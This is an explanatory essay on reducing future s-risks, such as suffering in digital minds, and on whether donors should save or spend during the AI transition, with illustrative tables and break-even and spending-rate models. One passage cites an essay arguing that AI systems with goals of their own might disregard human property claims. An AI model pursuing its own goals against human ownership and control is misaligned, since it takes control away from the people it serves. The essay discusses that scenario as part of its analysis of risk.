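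Advice from superintelligent AI wouldn't necessarily make successors care about preventing suffering. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) argues that if people begin with different values and reflect on them in different ways, their values may move further apart even if nobody makes a factual mistake. They may also have no interest in acting on what they learn. Much past moral progress happened because mistreated groups protested and went on strike, but chickens can't do that, and designers could make digital minds that never complain.

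A comment on the online post points out that even thoughtful humans might accept a huge risk of suffering for the sake of enormous happiness, or might believe that wrongdoers deserve to suffer. Successors may therefore not care enough about preventing astronomical suffering, even if they are human and have time to reflect.

But it doesn't follow that help would make no difference in most futures. Brauner and Grosse-Holz themselves expect kind preferences to be much more common than cruel ones. They also think the owners of digital workers could avoid most of the suffering while keeping most of the productivity, so even a little concern could prevent a lot of suffering. There could therefore be many futures in which some of the powerful care and others don't.

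### Three kinds of future

The value of preparing depends on who will be in charge:

- **Caring successors** want to prevent suffering and have the power to do it. They would probably work out for themselves most of what we could tell them.
- **Indifferent or hostile successors** would ignore our advice, and nobody else would be strong enough to act on it.
- **Divided successors** include some powerful parties who care about suffering and others who don't, and neither side can simply impose its will.

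Suppose preparation prevents 5% of the suffering in caring and divided futures and none in indifferent or hostile ones. The probabilities and amounts in the table are only illustrative.

| Who is in charge | Probability | Suffering if we don't prepare | Expected suffering | Expected suffering that preparation prevents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caring successors | 40% | 1 | 0.4 | 0.02 |
| Indifferent or hostile successors | 30% | 100 | 30 | 0 |
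| Divided successors | 30% | 40 | 12 | 0.6 |

Indifferent and hostile successors account for about 71% of the expected suffering, but 97% of the benefit of preparing comes from divided successors. If divided successors were only 3% likely, there would be little reason to prepare.

This result depends mostly on the assumption that we can't influence indifferent or hostile successors. If preparation prevented just 2% of the suffering they cause, it would do as much good there as in the divided futures. A book or a fund probably couldn't achieve this once such successors were in power. AI systems that refused to run torture simulations might achieve it, if the refusal was built in before a tyrant took control and the tyrant couldn't remove it.

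Changing which kind of future we get may be better still. With the numbers in the table, moving one percentage point of probability from indifferent or hostile successors to caring ones prevents 0.99 units of expected suffering, compared with 0.62 for all the preparation. Anyone who could do that during the AI transition should probably do it first.

Preparation can change the outcome when people in the future disagree, because the other side may have to give up very little to prevent suffering. DiGiovanni notes that where political institutions encourage compromise, even a minority who care about powerless beings could prevent a large share of incidental and natural s-risks. Suppose 20% of an assembly wants digital workers to be free of suffering, and the rest would lose 1% of output by agreeing. The minority could trade its votes on other matters for that protection. It would need to know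 what to ask for, and which designs avoid suffering for that 1% loss.

Divided futures also carry a risk of extortion, because threats to cause suffering work only on those who mind it. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* warns that if groups carry out such threats, the future could end up worse than nothing. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect few resources to go into such blackmail because it is bad for everyone, though commitment races are a reason to be less confident. Spreading compassion could therefore backfire by making extortion effective in a world that had been indifferent. Those who promote concern for suffering should also promote safer ways to bargain.

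### What preparation could consist of

Knowledge is the simplest thing to leave behind. DiGiovanni suggests writing detailed guides to what makes s-risks more likely, and studying subjects that would be useful in many situations, such as history, economics and game theory. Later people may have more information than we do but less time to prepare. In a divided future, a caring faction that already had a workable draft law could propose it in the first week of negotiations instead of the first year.

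MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that a law on digital minds could require that any sentient digital mind be able to express its interests accurately and refuse a task for good reasons. Because an owner could restart a mind from a saved copy, the law might also have to forbid reloading copies that had objected to it. Voting rights are harder to design. If every running copy had a vote, the minds that copied themselves fastest would win elections. Lawyers and philosophers could work on problems like this now, but almost nobody has tried.

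Norms could influence people who never read a guide. DiGiovanni observes that an s-risk can happen only if those with most of the power aren't motivated enough to prevent it. A widely shared norm against risking immense suffering would therefore help against many s-risks, including ones nobody has thought of. Arguments against retributivism, the belief that it is good in itself for wrongdoers to suffer, might also make deliberate cruelty less likely.

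But promoting values can go wrong. People with other values may campaign in the opposite direction, so that both sides waste their effort. Persuading people to care about more kinds of beings could lead them to create vast numbers of those beings, some with miserable lives. Promoting a norm against causing terrible suffering seems safer than promoting general enthusiasm for digital minds or wildlife. Ajantaival (2025), in *Addressing challenges for s-risk reduction*, recommends aims that many people already support for other reasons, such as international cooperation and safeguards against sadistic leaders. These should meet less resistance, but Ajantaival says there is no clear consensus on which aims are most promising.

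The remaining kind of preparation is having suitable people in position when decisions arise. Politicians and chief executives usually stay in office for years, so whoever holds power when superintelligence arrives may have gained it well beforehand. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that AI researchers could jointly refuse to work for companies or governments that cross certain lines. They would have to do this soon, because they will lose most of their bargaining power once AI can do their jobs.

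AI systems may fill many of these positions. An AI adviser could help a leader pursue narrow self-interest, or it could refuse and point out who would suffer. Developers already write specifications of how their models should behave, and MacAskill and Moorhouse think norms set in these documents could carry over to superintelligent advisers.

### How long would preparation last?

Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* discusses the frequent objection to this kind of work that the effects of our actions will wash out over time. The evidence against this objection is thin and covers decades or centuries, not millions of years.

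Treaties provide some of it. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that the last significant agreement on outer space has lasted nearly 60 years almost unchanged. Laplace's rule of succession gives a rough idea of what to expect from a treaty that has survived 59 years. The chance that it lasts another m years is

60 / (60 + m)

which is 67% for another 30 years, 11% for lasting until 2500, and 0.006% for another million years. Even these figures are generous, because they come from a treaty chosen for its long life.

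Some norms have outlasted the pressure that created them. *Convergence and Compromise* gives the example of the Mormon Church, which gave up polygamy in 1890 under pressure from the US government. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. Many countries abolished slavery because Britain pushed them to, and Germany and Japan adopted democratic values after losing a war. These cases suggest that a society can come to hold a norm sincerely within a few generations, even if it first accepted the norm for other reasons.

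These changes are weaker evidence for norms about suffering in digital minds, because powerful states imposed most of them and people who worry about s-risks have no comparable power. Forethought also suggests that liberal values may have spread because they suit economies that depend on educated workers, in which case they could fade once human labour loses its value. The record on concern for animals is also discouraging, since factory farming grew while liberal values were spreading.

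Knowledge is easy to store on computers, but getting people to use it is harder. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that officials could already take advice from impartial experts, yet often choose advisers for loyalty or personal ties. A guide to preventing s-risks would have to reach someone with some influence who wanted to read it.

That makes a continuing community of people more important than the documents, and communities are fragile. Suppose each 30-year generation has an 80% chance of passing on both its concern about s-risks and its knowledge of them. The chance that both survive for 90 years is then about 51%, but the chance that they last until 2500 is only about 3%. Raising the success rate to 95% per generation would raise the 2500 figure to about 44%, so it could be worth spending a lot to keep such a community from collapsing.

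Preparations like these could plausibly last long enough to affect a race for resources in the solar system or early bargaining between AI systems. They are unlikely to affect a meeting with aliens unless something much more durable preserves them, such as institutions that AI enforces. In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, MacAskill thinks it fairly likely that people alive today will see such mechanisms, but he isn't very confident. If they do, the best way to preserve a norm against torturing digital minds until the year 2500 may be to write it into the goals of the AI systems developers build during the transition, and into the first treaties those systems enforce.

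## Could resources saved for later do more than spending during the AI transition?

Patient philanthropy means investing resources now to spend them on doing good much later. Money is easier to hand down than concern or expertise, because an investment can grow while nobody thinks about it. Investing also lets a donor prepare for a later moment without knowing exactly what it will be.

### The case for patience

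MacAskill calculates that an investment returning 5% a year above inflation would grow about 17,000-fold in 200 years. Other people would get richer too, so the investment's influence would depend more on its share of the economy than on its size. If returns exceed economic growth by one percentage point, that share becomes about seven times as large in 200 years. The delay itself would matter very little to someone who wants to improve a future that might last for billions of years.

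Supporters of patient philanthropy attribute this advantage to the fact that most people would rather have money sooner than later, so borrowers have to pay them to wait. A donor who cares as much about suffering in 2226 as in 2026 collects that payment even though they were willing to wait anyway. In *The case for investing to give later*, Hoeijmakers (2020) examined seven factors and found it plausible that a donor's share of the economy would grow, even after allowing for expropriation (seizure by a government) and value drift (the tendency of people and institutions to abandon their original aims). Baumann finds patience especially attractive for s-risks because he expects most of them to arise late.

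But Baumann also points out that safe investments paid very little in 2020, so a patient donor would have had to hold risky ones, such as shares. An average return of 5% from risky investments is worth less than a guaranteed 5% to a donor whose spending has diminishing returns, because a gain adds less value than an equal loss removes. The fair figure to use is the certainty equivalent, which is the guaranteed return that the donor would find equally attractive.

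Suppose a portfolio returns 5.1% a year on average, with typical swings of about 20 percentage points. For a donor who does the same amount of extra good with each doubling of their money, the certainty equivalent (the guaranteed return they would value equally) is only about 3%. At that rate, money grows about 370-fold in 200 years instead of 17,000-fold, and if the economy also grows by 3% a year, the donor's money doesn't grow relative to the economy. Risk lowers the certainty equivalent less when returns diminish more slowly. If four times the money does twice the good, it is about 4%.

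Michael Dickens, who writes about how altruists should invest, replied to Baumann that low rates in 2020 didn't rule out safe investments, because rates might rise later, and that if impatient people dominate the market, they will keep rates high enough to reward patient ones. Baumann answered that 30-year bonds paid only 1–2% and a 100-year Austrian bond paid 0.88%, which is hard to reconcile with a market full of impatient people. Dickens countered that patient donors might wait for hundreds or thousands of years, far longer than 30 years. No bond lasts long enough to show who is right. Anyone who holds shares still has to make Baumann's adjustment for risk.

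### A break-even rule

Growth is only one of the things that determine whether saving does more good than spending. Saving wins if

G × S × V × R > 1

where

- G is the growth of the savings relative to all the resources in play,
- S is the chance that the savings survive and that someone can use them at the later moment,
- V is the chance that whoever controls them still pursues the original aim, and
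- R is the influence of a unit of resources at the later moment, divided by the influence of a unit now.

R compares what MacAskill calls influentialness at two times. Because G measures shares, a unit means a fixed share of the available resources, not a fixed sum of money. The chance of lock-in should be counted in S, not R, because savings are no use once the AI transition has settled the decision.

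What counts as "all the resources in play" depends on what the donor wants to buy. For a donor who hopes to buy star systems and keep them free of suffering, it means the whole economy. For one who funds research on digital minds, it is closer to what other donors spend on the same research.

### Would the money survive, and would it still serve the aim?

Dickens (2020), in *Estimating the philanthropic discount rate*, collected evidence on how often savings fail. He stresses that these are very preliminary guesses.

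| What goes wrong | Chance per year | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A government seizes the savings | 0–0.05% | Of 23 major countries, only Russia and China seized assets nationwide between 1900 and 2018 |
| Humanity goes extinct | 0.001–0.2% | Surveys and published estimates |
| AI makes money useless | 0.001–3% | Forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive |
| An institution fails or abandons its aim | 0.5% | Trammell's quick look at foundations from the past thousand years |
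| An individual stops giving | About 10% | Surveys of people in the effective altruism movement |

Over 20 years, the risks of seizure, extinction and money becoming useless give an S between about 0.5 and nearly 1. V would be about 0.9 for an institution but only 0.12 for an individual, which is a strong reason to put long-term savings in an institution.

The range for S is probably too optimistic now, because Dickens used forecasts from 2020 and earlier, which spread the arrival of human-level AI over several decades. If the AI transition happens within a few years, it is more like a single event that the savings either survive or don't.

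The online essay *On owning galaxies* argues that AI systems with goals of their own might respect each other's property but would have no reason to respect ours. It also argues that an AI that cared about humanity's interests would have no reason to preserve the distribution of wealth that existed when it arrived. On this view, S is close to zero whether or not developers solve alignment.

That seems too strong if governments and companies keep control of their AI systems, because many of the people in charge would benefit from existing property law. But *Dos Capital* lists several assumptions behind the idea that today's investors will end up owning galaxies, including that humans remain the main owners of capital, that they can invest sensibly in a world of much cleverer minds, that governments don't redistribute much wealth, and that everyone respects property claims of any size indefinitely.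 If each of the four had a 75% chance given the ones before it, all four would hold about 32% of the time. So an S of 0.3 is a reasonable illustration, though nobody has measured it.

Donors can reduce some of these risks by spreading their money across several funds. In an example from Dickens, Alice lives in France, Bob lives in Australia, and they share the same values. If a revolutionary government nationalises all private wealth in France, Bob still has his half. Spreading the money makes losing everything less likely, though it doesn't raise the average amount that survives. This helps when returns diminish. If four times the money does twice the good, keeping 70% of a budget for certain does 84% as much good as keeping all of it, while a 70% chance of keeping everything does 70% as much on average.

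This works only if the funds fail independently. *Perhaps the many failed philanthropies were not meant to be permanent?* includes an exchange about waqfs, Islamic charitable endowments that were meant to last forever but mostly didn't. Trammell objects to counting each closure as separate evidence, because one conquest could close all the waqfs in a region. If such a conquest has a 0.5% chance of happening each year, a waqf has a 0.7% chance of lasting 1,000 years. Someone who counted a billion tiny waqfs, all closed by the same conquest, might wrongly conclude that a waqf's chance of lasting that long was below one in a billion.

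A 0.7% chance of success could still be worth taking. If a small fund's returns exceeded economic growth by one percentage point a year for 1,000 years, its share of the economy would grow about 21,000-fold. Counting failures as zero, its average share would be about 140 times its starting share. Trammell's critic replies that no legal structure lets a charity accumulate wealth for that long. The AI transition, like a conquest, could also affect every fund in every country at once, in which case spreading money around would offer little protection.

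### Would a unit of resources do more later?

R is even harder to estimate than S and V. Opportunities can improve as people learn more, or get worse as other donors take the best ones. Dickens thinks either effect could be as large as 10% a year in some fields. At those rates, R over 20 years would be between 0.12 and 6.7.

The best data come from global health. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimated in 2012 that its most cost-effective charity needed about $2,070 (in 2015 dollars) to do as much good as saving a life. By 2019, its estimate for its best charity was about $440. Dickens warns against taking these estimates literally, and some of the change may reflect new estimation methods. He also argues that learning must eventually slow, because nobody can improve on the best possible action. Research on s-risks has no comparable record of costs.

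Other opportunities disappear while donors wait. *We need unhobbled donors*, a 2026 appeal, argues that a dollar spent that year can achieve things that a dollar spent in 2028 can't, partly because political opportunities are closing. It also predicts that some important but risky projects will remain unfunded even when much more money arrives.

### Three later moments

The following cases are illustrations. In the two settlement cases, returns exceed economic growth by one point a year.

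| | Settlement decision in 20 years | Settlement decision in 200 years | Alien encounter in 100 million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| G | 1.22 | 7.3 | At most a billion |
| S × V | 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 | 0.018, after losing 2% a year | About 4 × 10^−44, after losing a millionth a year |
| R must exceed | 3.9 | 7.8 | About 3 × 10^34 |

For a decision in 20 years, the savings gain 22% relative to the economy, which is far too little to offset the 79% chance that they are useless or serve a different aim. To make up for this, a unit of resources would have to become almost four times as influential, a gain of 7% a year. That is possible for rules on interstellar launches if the decision is then imminent and people know much more about which minds can suffer. It is less likely for control of the solar system's resources, because the AI transition may already have settled who has it.

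The result depends heavily on S. If S and V were both 0.9, R would only have to exceed about 1. If S were 0.05 and V stayed at 0.7, R would have to exceed 23.

If the decision comes in 200 years, savings have much more time to grow, but also more time to be lost. When returns exceed growth by one percentage point, savings outpace growth only if less than about 1% is lost each year. The 2% in the table is near the top of the 0.5–2.3% range that Dickens gives for institutions, which excludes changes in opportunities. With an annual loss of 0.5%, saving would do more than spending during the transition even if a unit of resources had only 40% of its present influence.

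It also matters whether the danger is spread evenly over time. Suppose the AI transition is a one-time danger that savings have a 30% chance of surviving, and savings that survive lose only 0.5% a year to everything else. R then has to exceed only 1.2 for a 200-year wait. Waiting 200 years could be more worthwhile than waiting 20, because the savings would have much longer to grow after the main danger had passed. This assumes that returns keep beating growth by one percentage point during and after the transition, which has no precedent.

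Saving for a meeting with aliens could be worthwhile only if the savings were almost indestructible. A fund that started with a billionth of the world's wealth would own everything after about 2,100 years, and its share couldn't grow during the remaining wait of almost 100 million years. With a constant R, it could break even only if its yearly chance of failure were below about one in five million. No charity has been nearly that secure, though an institution enforced by AI might be. A fund that owned everything would also be a kind of world government, and other people would have strong reasons to stop it long before then.

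### Saving until the transition is under way

The recent debate about patience mostly concerns a much shorter wait. In Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, a podcast episode from July 2026, MacAskill and his colleague Tom Davidson discuss saving money until AI progress accelerates sharply. They think a donor who takes this prospect seriously could plausibly earn 10 to 100 times their investment, because markets don't seem to have priced it in. Donors would still spend most of the money during the AI transition, but near its peak instead of now.

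MacAskill and Davidson also expect money to become easier to use. Charities now grow slowly because they struggle to hire good people, but a donor who could buy AI researchers could put thousands of them to work on a neglected subject within days. MacAskill and Davidson mention population ethics, the philosophy of how to value future populations, as a field that might benefit. Research into which digital minds can suffer might also benefit, to the extent that it depends on thinking rather than experiments. To guard against value drift, donors could irrevocably give their money to independent foundations with binding constitutions.

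MacAskill's main worry is that giving money away well may depend on years of practical experience that AI labour can't speed up. Manifund's *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, a reply from a platform that funds charitable projects, gives this problem more weight. It argues that new organisations need time to learn what works and earn trust, so donations made now create better opportunities in one to five years. A draft by MacAskill suggested that a large donor might give away 5% of their current budget before the end of 2029. Manifund thinks the figure should be 30–50%.

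Manifund's other main objection, which concerns G, is that many future donors already own shares in AI companies, so their money will grow just as fast. In Manifund's example, a donor with $1 billion could provide half of all philanthropic funding this year. If the donor waits until the money has grown tenfold, the $10 billion will be about 1% of the trillion dollars a year that other donors can then give, so G is only 0.02.

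Suppose S and V are both 0.9, since the wait is short and property law probably still works. If the savings grow tenfold and the other resources in play don't grow, saving does more than spending as long as R is above about 0.12. With Manifund's figures, R has to exceed about 60.

Manifund's objection may be weaker for s-risks. If the new donors ignore s-risks, their money doesn't compete with that of a donor who funds work on them, and a budget that grows tenfold can pay for much more of that work. But the donor might face higher prices, because rich companies and charities would be bidding for the same computing power. A donor would need to know how much of the new money is likely to go to s-risk work before deciding to wait.

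The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quoted in the comments on *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, gives a blunter argument against saving. He argues that by the time the donor spends the money, either humanity will have lost, or it will be winning and funding will be plentiful. R would be low in both cases. A commenter attributes MacAskill's position to his belief that futures where humanity survives differ enormously in value, so there would still be a great deal to influence.

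People who worry about s-risks have a similar reason to doubt Mowshowitz's conclusion. Humanity could keep control of AI and still fill space with suffering minds. Money might then be plentiful overall, with little of it available to prevent that suffering.

### Why the best answer may be a split

The break-even rule compares saving one unit of resources with spending it, but a donor should not necessarily do the same with every unit. If returns diminish, the first million pounds spent on a problem does more good than the tenth, so saving a little can be worthwhile even when saving everything would be a mistake.

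Let k be the good that a donor would do by saving the whole budget, divided by the good they would do by spending it all now. With the isoelastic function that Trammell uses, where η sets how fast returns diminish, the best division is

amount saved / amount spent now = k^(1/η)

If η and k are both 0.5, the donor should save a quarter as much as they spend, which is 20% of the budget. Compared with spending everything now, this does about 12% more good, while saving everything would do half as much.

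Diminishing returns also reduce the benefit of growth, because a larger fund does less good per pound. In this model, G appears in k as G^(1−η). The table applies this to the settlement decision in 20 years, using the same G, S and V as before and η = 0.5.

| R | Best share of the budget to save |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 18% |
| 4 | 46% |
| 10 | 84% |

So a donor who doubts that R is as high as 3.9 might still keep a modest reserve. But if returns diminish more slowly, the best choice is closer to saving everything or nothing. With η at 0.25 and k at 0.5, the donor should save only 6%.

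These shares apply to a donor who provides all the money for a cause, or to donors who coordinate. A small donor's best choice depends on what other donors do. If large foundations already save more than the best share, a small donor does more good by spending everything now, but if they spend everything, the small donor may do better to save. Forethought says the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors.

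80,000 Hours' *The emerging school of patient longtermism* reports broad support for splitting resources between spending now and saving for later. Even people who take patience seriously would spend some resources on today's most pressing problems, usually on AI safety and other efforts to reduce existential risks. Direct work now can also attract people who will be useful later.

### Models of how fast to spend

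A donor who decides to split a budget still has to choose how quickly to spend it. Dickens uses a model that the philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey published in 1928. The share of a fund to spend each year is

(r × (η − 1) + δ) / η

where r is the interest rate and δ is the yearly discount rate, which includes the risks of losing the money or its purpose. If η is 1, so that each doubling of spending adds the same amount of good, the share is simply δ. The range of 0.5–2.3% for institutions then becomes the range of spending rates. If η is 2, r is 5% and δ is 2%, the donor should spend 3.5% a year. If η is 0.5, the formula gives −1%. A negative rate means that the model has no best plan, because waiting a little longer always looks better.

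AI changes these results by adding something like a deadline. In another model of Dickens's, *How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?*, donors save everything if human-level AI is very unlikely within the decade. They spend about 3% a year once its median estimated arrival date is a few decades away or less, then spend more slowly if that date passes and it hasn't arrived.

Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, found that much faster spending was optimal. They modelled one funder who controls all the money for reducing risks from AI and can spend it on research or on influence over AI developers. Both make the funder better prepared when AGI arrives, and the chance of success rises with preparation along an S-shaped curve. A little preparation barely raises the chance, more raises it a lot, and beyond a certain point extra preparation again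 adds little. Success could mean avoiding an s-risk caused by AI.

Cook and Corlouer concluded that funders should usually spend between 5% and 35% of their capital each year. At the time, funders were spending at most 3%. The highest rate applied if AGI was likely by about 2030 and making it safe was hard. If safety was equally hard but AGI was likely only by about 2050, the best rate was around 5%, because money had time to grow until it could pay for enough preparation to matter. Poorer funders also had reason to save until they could afford the level of spending at which extra money makes the most difference.

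The model also allowed for a "fire alarm", a period just before AGI when the funder knows it is coming and can spend what remains. The expected outcome improved by 36% when the funder could spend 10% of the money during six months of warning, and by 56% when the funder could spend 20% during a year of warning. This supports keeping some money for that period, although the alarm also increased the best rate of spending beforehand.

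These figures are from 2022, when a median date of 2030 counted as a short timeline. Forecast timelines are now even shorter, so the fast-spending cases are the relevant ones. But the funder in Cook and Corlouer's model cares only about whether AGI goes well, so money left over after AGI arrives has no value. The model therefore can't show whether to save for a moment after the AI transition.

A newer model, in Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), has a similar limit. It considers how an AI company should divide its computing power during an 18-month period of very rapid progress. At first, half goes to making AI more capable, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. If the company takes extra computing power for safety from its customers, it should generally take a larger share early, because knowledge gained in the third month reduces the danger for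 the remaining 15 months, while the same knowledge gained in the 15th month helps for only three. Taking it later also deprives customers of more, since computing power becomes more valuable to them as models improve.

In Gan's scenario, spending early in this way reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial danger is lower. These figures depend on judgements about risk and aren't forecasts. Gan contrasts the result with growth models by Jones and by Aschenbrenner, in which a society may shift resources towards safety as it gets richer. The results differ partly because the danger in Gan's model ends when rapid progress does. S-risks could continue long afterwards, so early knowledge about them would be useful for longer, but there would also still be something for later spending to protect.

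### What a patient fund does now

The most developed example of saving to give later is the *Patient Philanthropy Fund*, run by Founders Pledge, an organisation that helps entrepreneurs give to charity. The fund aims to safeguard humanity's future in general and doesn't specialise in s-risks. It began with $1 million, according to *Announcing the Patient Philanthropy Fund*, and now holds about $3.25 million, including later donations. The money stays in a global share index fund until the managers find an exceptional opportunity, which might take centuries.

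Until then, the managers make one small grant a year to stay in practice. In September 2025 they gave METR $5,393 for its work measuring AI capabilities, which could help them judge when to spend the rest. That was about 0.17% of the fund's present size, well below the spending rates that Dickens's estimates imply and at most a thirtieth of Cook and Corlouer's.

Spending this slowly makes sense only if the exceptional opportunity is still to come. Founders Pledge plans to make the fund an independent charity after 10 years or when it reaches $100 million. If the AI Futures Project's forecasts are even roughly right, the managers will probably have to decide before then whether the AI transition is the opportunity they have been saving for.
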